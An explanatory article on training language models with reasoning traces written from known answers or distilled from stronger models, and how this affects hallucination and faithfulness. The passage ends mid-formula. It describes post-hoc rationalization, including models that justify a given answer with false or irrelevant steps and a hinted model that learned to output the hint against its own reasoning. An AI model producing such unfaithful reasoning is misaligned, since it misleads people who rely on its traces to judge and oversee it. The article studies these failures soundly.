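# Writing Reasoning Traces from Known Answers or Copying Them from a Stronger Model: Effects on Hallucination and Faithfulness

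## What is a reasoning trace written from a known answer?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text in which a language model works through a problem before it states an answer. Developers collect traces to train models, and they often have another model write them. An answer-blind trace comes from a model that is given only the question and reasons to its own answer. For an answer-conditioned trace, the prompt also includes the correct answer and asks for steps that lead to it. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls this second method rationalization, *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it reverse chain-of-thought generation, and *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls it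 answer leakage.

The usual way to train on traces is supervised fine-tuning. A developer takes a model that has already learned general language, gives it example texts, and adjusts its parameters to make each next token (a word or piece of a word) in those texts more probable. For reasoning, each example has a question, a trace and an answer. The model learns to reproduce the trace and the answer when given the question, but the procedure doesn't check whether each step is true.

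Including a trace between the question and the answer can improve a model's accuracy a good deal. Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, fine-tuned T5 XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. The model solved 8.11% of the test problems when trained on questions and answers alone, 19.94% when trained on the dataset's human-written solutions, and 21.99% when trained on traces from PaLM, a Google model about fifty times its size. On StrategyQA, whose questions need factual knowledge, training on human-written reasoning worked better than training on PaLM's traces.

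Few datasets include human reasoning. Peng and colleagues describe question-answer pairs as abundant and step-by-step derivations as scarce, and Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* that rationales (short traces) are expensive to produce by hand. So developers have a model write the traces. This model is the teacher, and the model that learns from the traces is the student. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, defines distillation as prompting one model and using its responses to train another. In full-trace distillation, the student learns from a stronger teacher's complete answer-blind reasoning and answers.

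Because teacher models make mistakes, most pipelines include a correctness filter. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2022) describes the standard version. The teacher, a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters, received a question and the phrase "Let's think step by step", then wrote a rationale and a final answer. The researchers kept the question, rationale and answer as a training example only if the final answer matched the ground-truth answer recorded in the dataset. This comparison takes little compute and needs no human reader, but it doesn't check anything before the final answer. It also removes every question that the teacher failed to solve.

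### Who writes, what the writer sees, and whose answer counts

Writing the reasoning from a known answer and copying it from a stronger model can overlap, because a developer decides separately which model writes the trace, whether that model sees the answer, and where the answer comes from.

A student model can be trained on traces it wrote itself. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, write traces for 935 maths problems, once from the question alone and once with the answer in the prompt and a request to reach it. They then fine-tuned copies of the same model on each set. A stronger model can write the traces instead, as GPT-3 did for Ho and colleagues.

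A stronger model can also be shown the answer before it writes a trace. Magister and colleagues prompted PaLM, a very large model from 2022, with eight worked examples and placed the answer directly after the question, before the reasoning. PaLM reached the right result on 59.98% of GSM8K questions without the answer and 79.37% with it. Even with the answer in its prompt, PaLM still ended on a wrong result about one time in five, and the researchers discarded those traces.

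In all these cases the answer came from the dataset, but a model can also supply it. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2023) starts from questions without recorded answers, so the teacher supplies both the answer and the reasoning, and there is no ground truth to filter against. Peng and colleagues used separate models for the two. They took 10,000 queries from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and obtained polished responses with Qwen3-Max, a large model. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, then wrote the reasoning with those responses in view.

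| Work | Who writes the trace | Does the writer see the answer? | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, answer-blind set | The student itself | No | Dataset |
| Lee and colleagues, answer-conditioned set | The student itself | Yes | Dataset |
| Ho and colleagues | A stronger model | No | Dataset |
| Magister and colleagues | A stronger model | Yes | Dataset |
| *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* | A stronger model | No | The stronger model |
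| Peng and colleagues | A smaller model | Yes | A stronger model |

Suppose traces from a strong teacher that didn't see the answer beat traces that a weak model wrote from the answer key. The stronger writer, the hidden answer, or both could explain the result. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the writer the same.

### Two distributions of traces

Given a question, a language model assigns a probability to every possible trace, and each run draws one. P(trace | question) denotes these probabilities when the prompt contains only the question, and P(trace | question, answer) denotes them when the prompt also contains the answer. The vertical bar means "given".

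A deployed model is given the question without the answer, so it can only sample a trace from P(trace | question). A student trained on samples from P(trace | question, answer) therefore learns to imitate a writer that had the answer, which the student will not have when deployed. Peng and colleagues call this a train-inference mismatch. It is easy to overlook in the finished dataset because developers normally remove the answer from the prompt before training, so the trace looks as if it was written from the question alone.

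### Twelve pens

Suppose a shop sells pens at 3 for £2, and the question is what 12 pens cost. The dataset records the answer £8. Here are two traces that a model might write:

- *Grouping trace:* 12 / 3 = 4, so there are four groups of three pens. 4 × 2 = 8. The answer is £8.
- *Free-pens trace:* 4 of the 12 pens are free, so the price is £8.

Both traces end in £8 and pass the correctness filter, but only the grouping trace is valid, meaning that its steps are true and the answer follows from them. The free-pens trace treats "3 for £2" as "three for the price of two" and prices the eight remaining pens at £1 each. Neither the free pens nor the £1 price is in the question, so the trace contains a hallucination, a statement that is false or that the supplied material does not support. The trace reaches £8 by coincidence. If the shop charged £2.50 for three pens, grouping would give the correct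 £10, but the free-pens reasoning would still give £8.

Faithfulness is a separate property. A trace is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. A reader cannot tell from the text alone whether a trace is faithful. Two models could write the grouping trace word for word after reaching £8 in different ways. The first had only the question, divided 12 by 3, and used the result to work out the answer. The second had £8 in its prompt, took that as its answer, and composed arithmetic to fit. Both traces are equally valid, but the second model's trace is a post-hoc rationalization, a justification for an answer that was already fixed. The free-pens trace could be faithful despite its bad reasoning, if a model really did misread the offer and reach £8 that way.

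Hiding the answer doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. A model given only the question might guess £8 immediately and write the division afterwards. It might also do the division even when the answer is in its prompt. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by experiment instead of by reading the traces.

Ho and colleagues counted real traces like the free-pens one. They checked by hand the teacher's reasoning on Date Understanding, a multiple-choice set of questions about calendar dates. Of 170 traces with the correct answer, 123 had sound reasoning. The other 28% contained wrong steps or misleading irrelevant ones. It is easy to reach the right answer by luck in multiple choice, so the share of flawed traces would probably be lower on questions with open numerical answers.

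A student with 6.7 billion parameters scored 60.36% after training on all 170 traces, 54.95% after training on the 123 with sound reasoning, and 50.45% after training on a random 123 of the 170. The student learned more per example from sound reasoning, but removing the faulty examples still lowered its score because the training set shrank. These training sets are tiny and come from one task, and the scores count only final answers, so they don't show whether the students' own reasoning got worse.

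The filter also complicates the notation. Write *x* for the question, *y* for the ground-truth answer and *z* for a trace, and let *c(z, y)* be 1 if the trace ends in *y* and 0 otherwise. Phan and colleagues work with the distribution that follows when a model writes from the question alone and a filter keeps the correct results:

$$p(z \mid x, y) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\, c(z, y)}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid x)\, c(z', y)}$$

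Strictly speaking, the filtered traces also follow a distribution given the question and the answer, although the model that wrote them never saw the answer. Filtering preserves the proportions among traces that reach the right answer. If a model without the answer writes the grouping trace 60 times in 100, the free-pens trace 10 times and something with a wrong result 30 times, the filter leaves 60 and 10, so one in seven of the remaining traces is invalid. A model with £8 in its prompt follows a different distribution, which Phan and colleagues call a hinted guide, and its ratio of grouping to free-pens traces may be higher or lower than six to one. When Lee and colleagues or Peng and colleagues write P(trace | question, answer), they mean the hinted distribution.

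### From short rationales to full traces

Full-trace distillation grew out of work with much shorter texts. The studies by Ho and colleagues and by Magister and colleagues both appeared in December 2022, and Ho and colleagues at first capped the teacher's rationale at 128 tokens. The next year Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, used rationales as a side task. PaLM wrote a rationale and a label for each input, and a small T5 model learned to produce the label in response to one prefix and the rationale in response to another. The training objective added the two errors together,

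$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}},$$

where λ sets the weight of the rationale. The labels could come from people or, where nobody had labelled the data, from PaLM itself. On one benchmark a T5 model with 770 million parameters outperformed PaLM with 540 billion, using 80% of the available data. This student did not have to reason in writing when someone used it, since the label prefix alone was enough. In *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, from the same year, the student wrote out its chain of thought and then its answer, which is closer to current practice.

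*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes generating traces at a much larger scale. DeepSeek first trained a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers in the required format without constraining how the model reasoned. The model's traces grew long and began to include checking, reconsidering and trying other approaches. To build data for supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek then sampled several responses per question from an intermediate version of R1, kept the correct ones, and removed hard-to-read text such as reasoning in mixed languages. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 more examples on writing, factual questions and other tasks. The maths examples average 6,094 tokens, nearly fifty times the cap that Ho and colleagues first used.

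DeepSeek used about 800,000 such samples to fine-tune smaller open models, including versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), these distilled models outperformed small models that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning. Other groups soon tried to reproduce the distilled models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys their datasets, which typically pair maths or coding problems with one or more R1 traces that passed a check.

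The method is now routine. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes how developers commonly fine-tune models of up to roughly 32 billion parameters on ready-made traces from a large teacher, cutting off any trace longer than 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. *The distillation panic*, an essay in the language-model newsletter Interconnects, describes two common uses of distillation. One is to transfer a particular skill, such as maths or coding. The other, broader use is to have strong models supply example responses, preference data and checks throughout the later stages of training.

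Copying a full trace requires access to one, and the strongest closed models no longer provide it. Wang's *TraceForge* (2026) notes that they return only an answer or a short summary of their reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) presents protecting exact reasoning traces as a safety measure. Distilling open models remains common practice, but anyone distilling these closed models again has answers without full traces. *TraceForge* keeps the teacher's answer and has another model write a trace that leads to it. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) also reconstructs reasoning from a teacher's final response. Both methods produce answer-conditioned traces, but the answer comes from a stronger model instead of an answer key.

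## How are such traces produced, and why might seeing the answer help?

A correctness filter discards every question the writing model fails to solve, and those are often the questions a student could learn the most from. Showing the model the answer can produce traces for them. Zelikman and colleagues did this in STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), where a model writes its own training traces and is shown the answer only after it has failed without it.

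### STaR, step by step

Zelikman and colleagues started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a dataset of questions and answers, and about ten worked examples with written reasoning. Each round has six steps:

1. The model receives the worked examples and a new question, and writes a trace and an answer.
2. If the answer matches the ground truth, the trace goes into the training set.
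3. If it doesn't match, the model tries again with a hint. On a multiple-choice question, the hint is the word "CORRECT" beside the right option.
4. If the second trace ends in the right answer, it goes into the training set too. The researchers delete the hint from the question, as if the model had solved the problem unaided.
5. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original GPT-J on the training set. Starting afresh each time limits overfitting.
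6. The fine-tuned model writes the traces for the next round, and the loop continues until accuracy stops rising.

Without the hint, the training set contains only questions that the model can already solve, so progress stops once it solves no new ones.

Hints clearly raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-J scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone, 68.8% with STaR but no hints, and 72.5% with hints. A GPT-3 model thirty times larger, fine-tuned on answers alone, scored 73.0%. Hints also raised the share of training questions with a usable trace from 69.7% to 86.7%. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, GPT-J scored 5.8% with answers alone, 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them. The 0.6-point gain is weak evidence that hints help, because they recovered only 0.5% of the training questions and the run with hints lasted ten rounds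 longer. In a third task, adding long numbers, the model without hints mostly had to master one length before it improved on the next. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from below 1% to 32% after one round.

STaR assumes that a trace with the right answer is probably a good trace. For addition this is nearly always true, since a mistake in the working almost always makes the sum wrong. On a five-option question, a guess is right 20% of the time and simple word association about 30%. Zelikman and colleagues warn that tasks where guessing often works, such as yes-or-no questions, produce many poor rationales, and they leave open how to filter them. One of their questions asks where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run home. The trace reads "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree". The answer is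 correct and the first sentence is true, but that sentence gives no reason for the answer.

A worse failure appeared when the researchers left hints in some of the training examples so that the model would still be able to use them. The model learned that the final answer always matches the hint. When asked where Billy might have been waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then concluded that the answer was the train station. The filter would accept this trace because the train station was the recorded answer.

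Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales by how well they justified the answer. The workers were 30% more likely to rank a STaR-trained model's rationale above one from the original GPT-J. But that STaR model was trained without hints, so the ranking does not measure the quality of hinted traces.

Instead of giving hints, one can sample more attempts at a higher temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random. With GPT-J this consistently made the trained model worse, because more traces reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Phan and colleagues later sampled at a higher temperature from PaLM 2, a stronger Google model, and also found such traces, but the model still improved on most tasks. Repeated sampling therefore seems less of a problem when a stronger model writes the traces.

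### Asking outright for an explanation

A developer can also skip the unaided attempt and give a stronger model the question and answer together. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) give a complete recipe in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, which is about a side effect of fine-tuning. A model that normally reasons in writing can stop writing traces altogether when trained on questions and answers without them. One possible remedy is to add traces to the training data.

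For each of the dataset's 2,674 chemistry questions, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the question and the target response, which contained the answer and a short explanation. They asked it for a concise summary of the reasoning steps that lead to the answer, placed inside tags and beginning with "Okay, ". The first request produced a usable trace for 1,915 questions and a second attempt added 493, for a total of 2,408 (90.1%). The other 266 questions stayed in the training set without traces. A trace counted as usable if a program could extract some text from between the tags. The recipe includes no check that the steps were true or that they led to the answer, so the 90.1% does not measure the quality of the reasoning.

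Twist and colleagues fine-tuned four open reasoning models on the result. The table gives chemistry accuracy, followed by the share of responses with a complete written trace.

| Student | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without traces | Fine-tuned with GPT-5-mini's traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9% / 73.0% | 54.1% / 0.0% | 50.8% / 99.2% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 32.4% / 57.4% | 54.5% / 0.2% | 55.3% / 98.2% |
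| Nemotron-7B | 34.0% / 73.0% | 53.5% / 0.0% | 44.7% / 97.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 23.8% / 83.6% | 19.9% / 59.2% | 10.9% / 23.6% |

The added traces kept three student models writing out their reasoning. Given margins of error of about 7 points, they did not clearly make these models more accurate than without them, and Nemotron-7B scored lower. Olmo-3-7B's written reasoning and accuracy both got worse. It usually began a trace but never finished it, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 96.5% before fine-tuning to 21.1%, compared with 41.4% after fine-tuning without traces. Twist and colleagues suspect a clash with the model's earlier reinforcement learning but did not establish the cause.

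Models have changed a lot since STaR. In the same measurements, Qwen3-8B solved 95.3% of a GSM8K sample before any of this training, whereas GPT-J with hints reached 10.7% in STaR.

Twist and colleagues didn't test traces that GPT-5-mini wrote without the answer, so their experiment can't show whether seeing it helped or hurt. Lee and colleagues made that comparison and found that training on answer-conditioned traces gave much worse results.

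### The probability argument

In theory, showing the model the answer could reduce wasted sampling. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) points out that traces sampled from the question alone may seldom lead to the target answer when the question is hard. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* that fine-tuning on filtered traces and reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward both implicitly weight questions by the model's existing accuracy, which biases training towards easy questions.

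*RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof that conditioning on the answer improves the average trace in a specific sense. Its motivation was an observation from cognitive science that explaining why an answer is right is often easier than finding it.

As before, *x* is the question, *y* the correct answer and *z* a trace. Let *s(z)* be the probability that the model gives the correct answer after writing trace *z*:

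$$s(z) = p(y \mid x, z)$$

Now average *s* over the traces that the model writes from the question alone. The result, μ, is simply the model's chance of answering correctly:

$$\mu = E[s] = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, s(z) = p(y \mid x)$$

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each trace once we condition on the correct answer:

$$p(z \mid x, y) = \frac{p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} = \frac{s(z)}{\mu}\, p(z \mid x)$$

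Conditioning multiplies each trace's probability by *s(z)*/μ, so traces that lead to the answer more often than average gain and the others lose. To find the new average of *s*, multiply each *s(z)* by its new probability and add up:

$$E[s \mid y] = \sum_z s(z)\, \frac{s(z)}{\mu}\, p(z \mid x) = \frac{E[s^2]}{E[s]}$$

Since E[*s*²] equals μ² plus the variance of *s*, this is the same as

$$E[s \mid y] = \mu + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mu}$$

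A variance is never negative, so the average can't fall. It stays the same only when every trace has an equal chance of leading to the answer.

Suppose a model can write just three traces for some question:

| Trace | Probability from the question alone | *s* | Product | Probability given the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.11 |
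| Total | 1.00 | | 0.270 | 1.00 |

The products add up to μ = 0.27, and dividing each by 0.27 gives the last column. E[*s*²] is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.0025 = 0.1575, so the average of *s* rises from 0.27 to 0.1575 / 0.27 = 0.58. Trace C, the usual dead end, falls from 60% of traces to 11%.

### When the trace that gains is false

Now suppose that trace B rests on a false statement, while A and C contain only true ones. The average of *s* still more than doubles, but the share of traces with a false statement rises from 0.30 to 0.56, because the theorem favours traces that reach the answer, whether or not they are true.

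The same algebra shows when truth would improve as well. Let *t(z)* be 1 if everything in the trace is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$E[t \mid y] = \frac{E[t\,s]}{\mu} = E[t] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(t, s)}{\mu}$$

Conditioning on the answer raises the share of true traces only when the covariance is positive, meaning that true traces reach the right answer more often than false ones. In the example, the covariance is negative and the share falls from 0.70 to 0.44. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) attaches a similar condition to its own version of the theorem. Its measure of quality combines reaching the answer with being short, and its guarantee requires that this measure not be negatively correlated with reaching the answer.

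True reasoning and correct answers are probably less correlated in multiple choice, where luck plays a larger part. In an example from Phan and colleagues, loquats are the cheapest fruit at a stand and plums cost less than apples. Their model falsely wrote that apples cost less than loquats, but still picked the correct option, that plums are the second-most expensive. They found traces with false reasoning and a correct answer much less often on GSM8K than on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks that are typically multiple choice.

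### Sampling the same distribution without showing the answer

Filtering traces for correctness already gives the full improvement guaranteed by the theorem, without putting the answer in a prompt. The model generates trace *z* with probability *p(z | x)* and the filter keeps it with probability *s(z)*, so the kept traces follow the proportions given by Bayes' rule. The possible benefit of including the answer in the prompt is needing fewer attempts. Filtering takes an average of 1/μ attempts for each trace it keeps, which is about 4 in the example but 1,000 for a question that the model solves once in a thousand tries.

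TRICE, the training method of Phan and colleagues, builds on this exact distribution. It treats the trace as a hidden variable: the dataset records the question and the answer, and the trace that connects them is missing. The aim is to raise the total probability of all traces that end in the right answer, without favouring any particular one. That total is μ. To raise it, training follows the gradient (written ∇), the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters increases μ fastest:

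$$\nabla \log \mu = E\left[\,\nabla \log p(z \mid x) \;\middle|\; y\,\right]$$

In words, draw traces from the distribution given the answer, and make each of them more probable given the question alone.

TRICE draws traces using a memory that holds one trace per question. The first trace may come from a prompt that includes the answer. Whenever a question comes up in training, the model writes a new trace without seeing the answer. If the new trace is correct, it replaces the stored one, so a trace written with the answer in the prompt stays only until the model solves the question itself. The model then trains on the stored trace if it is correct. As replacements accumulate, the stored traces approach the exact distribution of traces conditional on the correct answer. A refined version also trains the model to make failed attempts less probable.

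Phan and colleagues compared TRICE with their own version of STaR and with plain filtering of four samples per question. On BIG-Bench Hard, PaLM 2 scored 62.0% with STaR, 64.6% with filtering and 72.8% with TRICE. On GSM8K, filtering did best at 77.9%, followed by TRICE at 74.7% and STaR at 53.5%. TRICE ended up with a correct trace for 98.8% of the GSM8K training questions and STaR for 80.2%. Hints were only one of several differences between the methods. STaR also trained for many steps on the same set of traces, which Phan and colleagues think the model memorized.

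In a separate test on GSM8K, filling TRICE's memory with traces from a prompt that included the answer as a hint led to slower learning and worse results than starting from the question alone, so the TRICE paper dropped the hint for that dataset. The paper suggests that a visible answer sometimes encourages untrustworthy explanations, though it did not formally grade the reasoning.

### Why a prompt only approximates it

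The conditional distribution in the theorem combines the model's predictions of which traces follow the question and which answers follow the question and a trace. When the prompt contains the answer, the model makes a third prediction, of the text that follows a question and its answer. Ordinary training doesn't force this prediction to agree with the other two. *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) argues that a sufficiently pretrained model can still serve as an estimator without extra training, because every reasoning token can depend on the answer before it. It also identifies a "blind spot", since the answer tokens can't depend on the reasoning that comes after them. Chen and colleagues call their own prompt with the answer an "engineering approximation".

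The gap matters most for traces that only assert the answer. The trace "It must be geothermal" has an *s* close to 1, because it already states the right answer. If the model rarely writes such a trace from the question, the trace stays rare under the exact distribution, because conditioning can multiply its probability by at most 1/μ, or 3.7 in the three-trace example. A model with "geothermal" in its prompt has no such limit and can easily write the sentence.

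Phan and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a separate model, the "guide", to write traces with the answer in view. They wanted it to learn the distribution of traces conditional on the answer. Instead, it learned to write nearly the same reasoning as the model given only the question, and then paste in the correct answer. They measured the difference between the two models with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. In one run, the divergence was about 0.61 nats (a unit of information) over the whole of the reasoning and about 42.5 nats over the final answer. In one example, the guide calculated that a man who renovated a house had lost $10,000, then gave his profit as $70,000, the recorded answer.

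Lin and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They collected 50 hard questions that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, had failed in all eight attempts, put the correct answer in the prompt, and asked the model for the reasoning. GPT-5, acting as judge, found that in more than half of the cases the reasoning was correct and showed no sign of relying on the answer. The judge also had the correct answer, and its instructions covered logic and coherence but did not include checking facts against a source.

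Lin and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked which renewable source has the highest capacity factor, the ratio of a plant's actual output to its maximum possible output. From the question alone, the model put hydroelectric power at 80–90% and geothermal at 50–60%, and chose hydroelectric. With geothermal marked as the answer, it put hydroelectric at 40–60% and geothermal at 60–70% or more. Lin and colleagues describe the second set of estimates as more accurate, but the prompt had supplied only the answer, not any figures. Perhaps the answer helped the model retrieve better figures, or perhaps the model adjusted its figures to fit the answer. Because the answer was correct, the figures would change in the same way under either explanation. Marking wind, a wrong option, as correct would help to distinguish them.

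### RAVR's training method and results

During training, RAVR uses answer-conditioned traces to improve the traces that the model writes without the answer. The same model writes both kinds, from different prompts. The prompt with the answer asks for a first-person monologue, as if the writer were seeing the problem for the first time, and forbids any hint that the answer was available. Lin and colleagues contrast this single model with earlier work that uses reinforcement learning to train a separate teacher to explain known solutions.

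Write *q(z | x, y)* for the distribution of traces under the prompt with the answer. The training objective starts from a standard inequality:

$$\log p(y \mid x) \ge E_{z \sim q}\left[\log p(y \mid x, z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid x, y)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\right)$$

The left side is the chance of a right answer from the question alone, which is what matters in use. Raising the right side raises a lower bound on that chance. The first term favours traces that make the answer likely. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the answer-conditioned and question-only traces, and it penalizes explanations that the model would be unlikely to write without the answer. This penalty discourages bare assertions and draws the question-only traces towards the answer-conditioned ones. The inequality holds for any *q*, so the prompt doesn't have to reproduce the exact conditional distribution,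 though a poor approximation lowers the bound.

RAVR rewards an answer-conditioned trace according to how much more probable it makes the answer than the model's average question-only trace does. A trace that brings no improvement gets zero reward. The same reward weights the divergence term, so the model learns most from answer-conditioned traces that clearly improve on its question-only ones. The model also continues to train on reasoning from the question alone.

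Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B in this way on CrossThink-QA, a general reasoning dataset, and compared RAVR with GRPO and DAPO, two common reinforcement-learning methods that use the answer only to score responses. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 21.46% before training, 34.97% with GRPO, 35.35% with DAPO and 40.91% with RAVR. The starting score is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so part of every method's gain may come from finishing answers within the token limit. Differences on the other tests were small. The model scored 55.88% with RAVR and 55.18% with GRPO on MMLU-Pro, a broader set of exam questions, and averaged 42.92% with RAVR and 42.65% with GRPO on four maths tests. When trained on maths problems instead, it averaged 45.02% over all six tests with RAVR and 44.26% with DAPO.

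RAVR with eight sampled responses per question matched or beat GRPO with 24 on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which supports the view that showing the answer mainly reduces the number of attempts needed. But the benefit seems to depend on the subject. Removing the divergence term slightly improved results on the maths data, and Lin and colleagues suggest that in maths an answer adds little beyond flagging errors and discouraging overthinking. STaR's hints had also added almost nothing on GSM8K.

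Training also changed the style of the reasoning. The RAVR model wrote "wait" less often and "therefore" more often than the GRPO model. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign of stronger problem-solving, and they also note that answer-conditioned traces tend to stop once they reach the known answer. A student model that imitates such traces could hesitate less without getting better at noticing its mistakes. The benchmarks score only final answers, so they can't be used to tell these two explanations apart.

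Chen and colleagues adapted the approach to shorten reasoning. They delete the final answer from each answer-conditioned trace and measure how probable the correct answer is given the question and the remaining text. A trace earns a positive score only if it makes the correct answer more probable than the average question-only trace does. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 47.17% to 54.18% on average over four maths tests, while its traces shrank from 7,056 tokens to 3,938. The filter is meant to exclude traces that depend on having seen the answer, but a trace that states the answer early and repeats it at the end would still score well, because the method removes only the final statement.

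## Does showing the correct answer reduce hallucination in the explanation?

There are good reasons to expect that showing a model the correct answer would reduce hallucination in its explanation. A model with the correct answer in its prompt seldom produces an argument for a wrong one, and the answer establishes what the explanation has to be about. The model also only has to connect the question to a known answer, so it can write less and make fewer guesses. Without the answer, it must try out possibilities, and in each attempt it may get a figure wrong or make up a fact to continue its reasoning. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* that if flawed reasoning comes from uncertainty about the answer, the simplest fix is to supply the answer and ask only for a justification.

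A correctness filter already removes traces with wrong final answers. The argument that showing the answer reduces hallucination therefore depends on whether it keeps the explanation on topic and leads the model to invent less in the steps before the answer.

### What the answer leaves open

Giving a model the answer fixes the conclusion of its trace, but not which facts it states or how it connects them. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes three explanations that one model wrote about whether a dozen pickles are good for easing hypertension, each with the recorded answer, no, in the prompt. In one, the model states that a dozen pickles have about 1,000 calories, half of what a person needs in a day. In another, it states that pickles are acidic and that acidic foods are not good for easing hypertension. In the last, it gives the recommended daily intake of sodium as 2,400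 mg and the sodium in a dozen pickles as about 0.5 g.

The calorie figure is far too high, and acidity is irrelevant. Salt is the right subject, but 0.5 g is only about a fifth of 2,400 mg, so on these figures the pickles would be fairly harmless. A dozen real pickles contain several grams of sodium. All three explanations support the recorded answer, so a correctness filter would keep them all.

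### Making the explanation depend on the answer

SCOTT began with a manual check of 100 rationales that GPT-3 had written for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Of these, 42% added nothing to what the question already stated, and 37% did not justify the answer. Wang and colleagues attribute both failures to hallucination, by which they mean text that is not grounded in the input. A rationale that adds nothing can therefore count as hallucination even if every sentence in it is true.

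Their own teacher was GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. It received a few worked examples, a question and the correct answer. One question was whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, and the correct answer was no. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, the model wrote that the back is a part of the body and not a fruit, and concluded that someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries. Both premises are true but irrelevant to the question.

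To get more relevant text, the researchers used contrastive decoding. At each token they ran the teacher twice, once with the correct answer *a\** in the prompt and once with a replacement *a′*, which was either blank or a wrong answer. For question *q* and the tokens written so far, *t*<sub><*i*</sub>, the score *G* measures how much more plausible a token becomes because of the correct answer:

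$$G(t_i) = \log \frac{P(t_i \mid q, a^*, t_{<i})}{P(t_i \mid q, a', t_{<i})}$$

The teacher then writes the token with the highest total of ordinary log-probability and *G*:

$$t_i^* = \arg\max_{t_i} \left[\log P(t_i \mid q, a^*, t_{<i}) + G(t_i)\right]$$

Suppose "body" has a probability of 0.30 under either prompt, while "spine" has 0.20 with the correct answer and 0.05 with the replacement. Greedy decoding picks "body". Under contrastive decoding, "body" scores log 0.30 + log 1 = −1.20 and "spine" scores log 0.20 + log 4 = −0.22, so "spine" wins. For the strawberry question, contrasting with a blank produced the explanation that manual labour can cause back pain, while contrasting with "yes" produced the explanation that the spine supports the body, so someone with back pain could not pick strawberries.

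Three annotators judged 100 rationales for StrategyQA. The table shows the share that met each criterion.

| Decoding method | Grammatical | Adds new information | Supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Contrast with a blank | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with a wrong answer | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

The teacher was given the correct answer in all three rows, but more than half of its rationales failed to support that answer with plain greedy decoding, and more than a third failed with the best method. The improvement from 0.48 to 0.63 is probably real, but its size is uncertain because agreement between annotators was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

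None of the three criteria covers whether the rationale is true, and contrastive decoding doesn't check this either. It raises any token whose probability depends on the answer, even if the token is part of an invented fact. The facts did improve in some of the paper's examples. Asked to explain why the writer Sam Harris does not worship Shiva, the teacher stated under greedy decoding that Harris is a Hindu, and under contrastive decoding that he is an atheist. The pickle example went less well. Annotators rated the explanations about acidity and sodium above the one about calories, so a more relevant explanation with a wrong figure beat a less relevant one that also had a wrong figure.

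The paper's automatic measure, simulatability, has the same limitation. A separate model, the simulator, tries to predict the correct answer from the question *q* alone and then from the question and the rationale *r*. The score is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{LAS} = \text{Acc}(q, r \rightarrow a^*) - \text{Acc}(q \rightarrow a^*)$$

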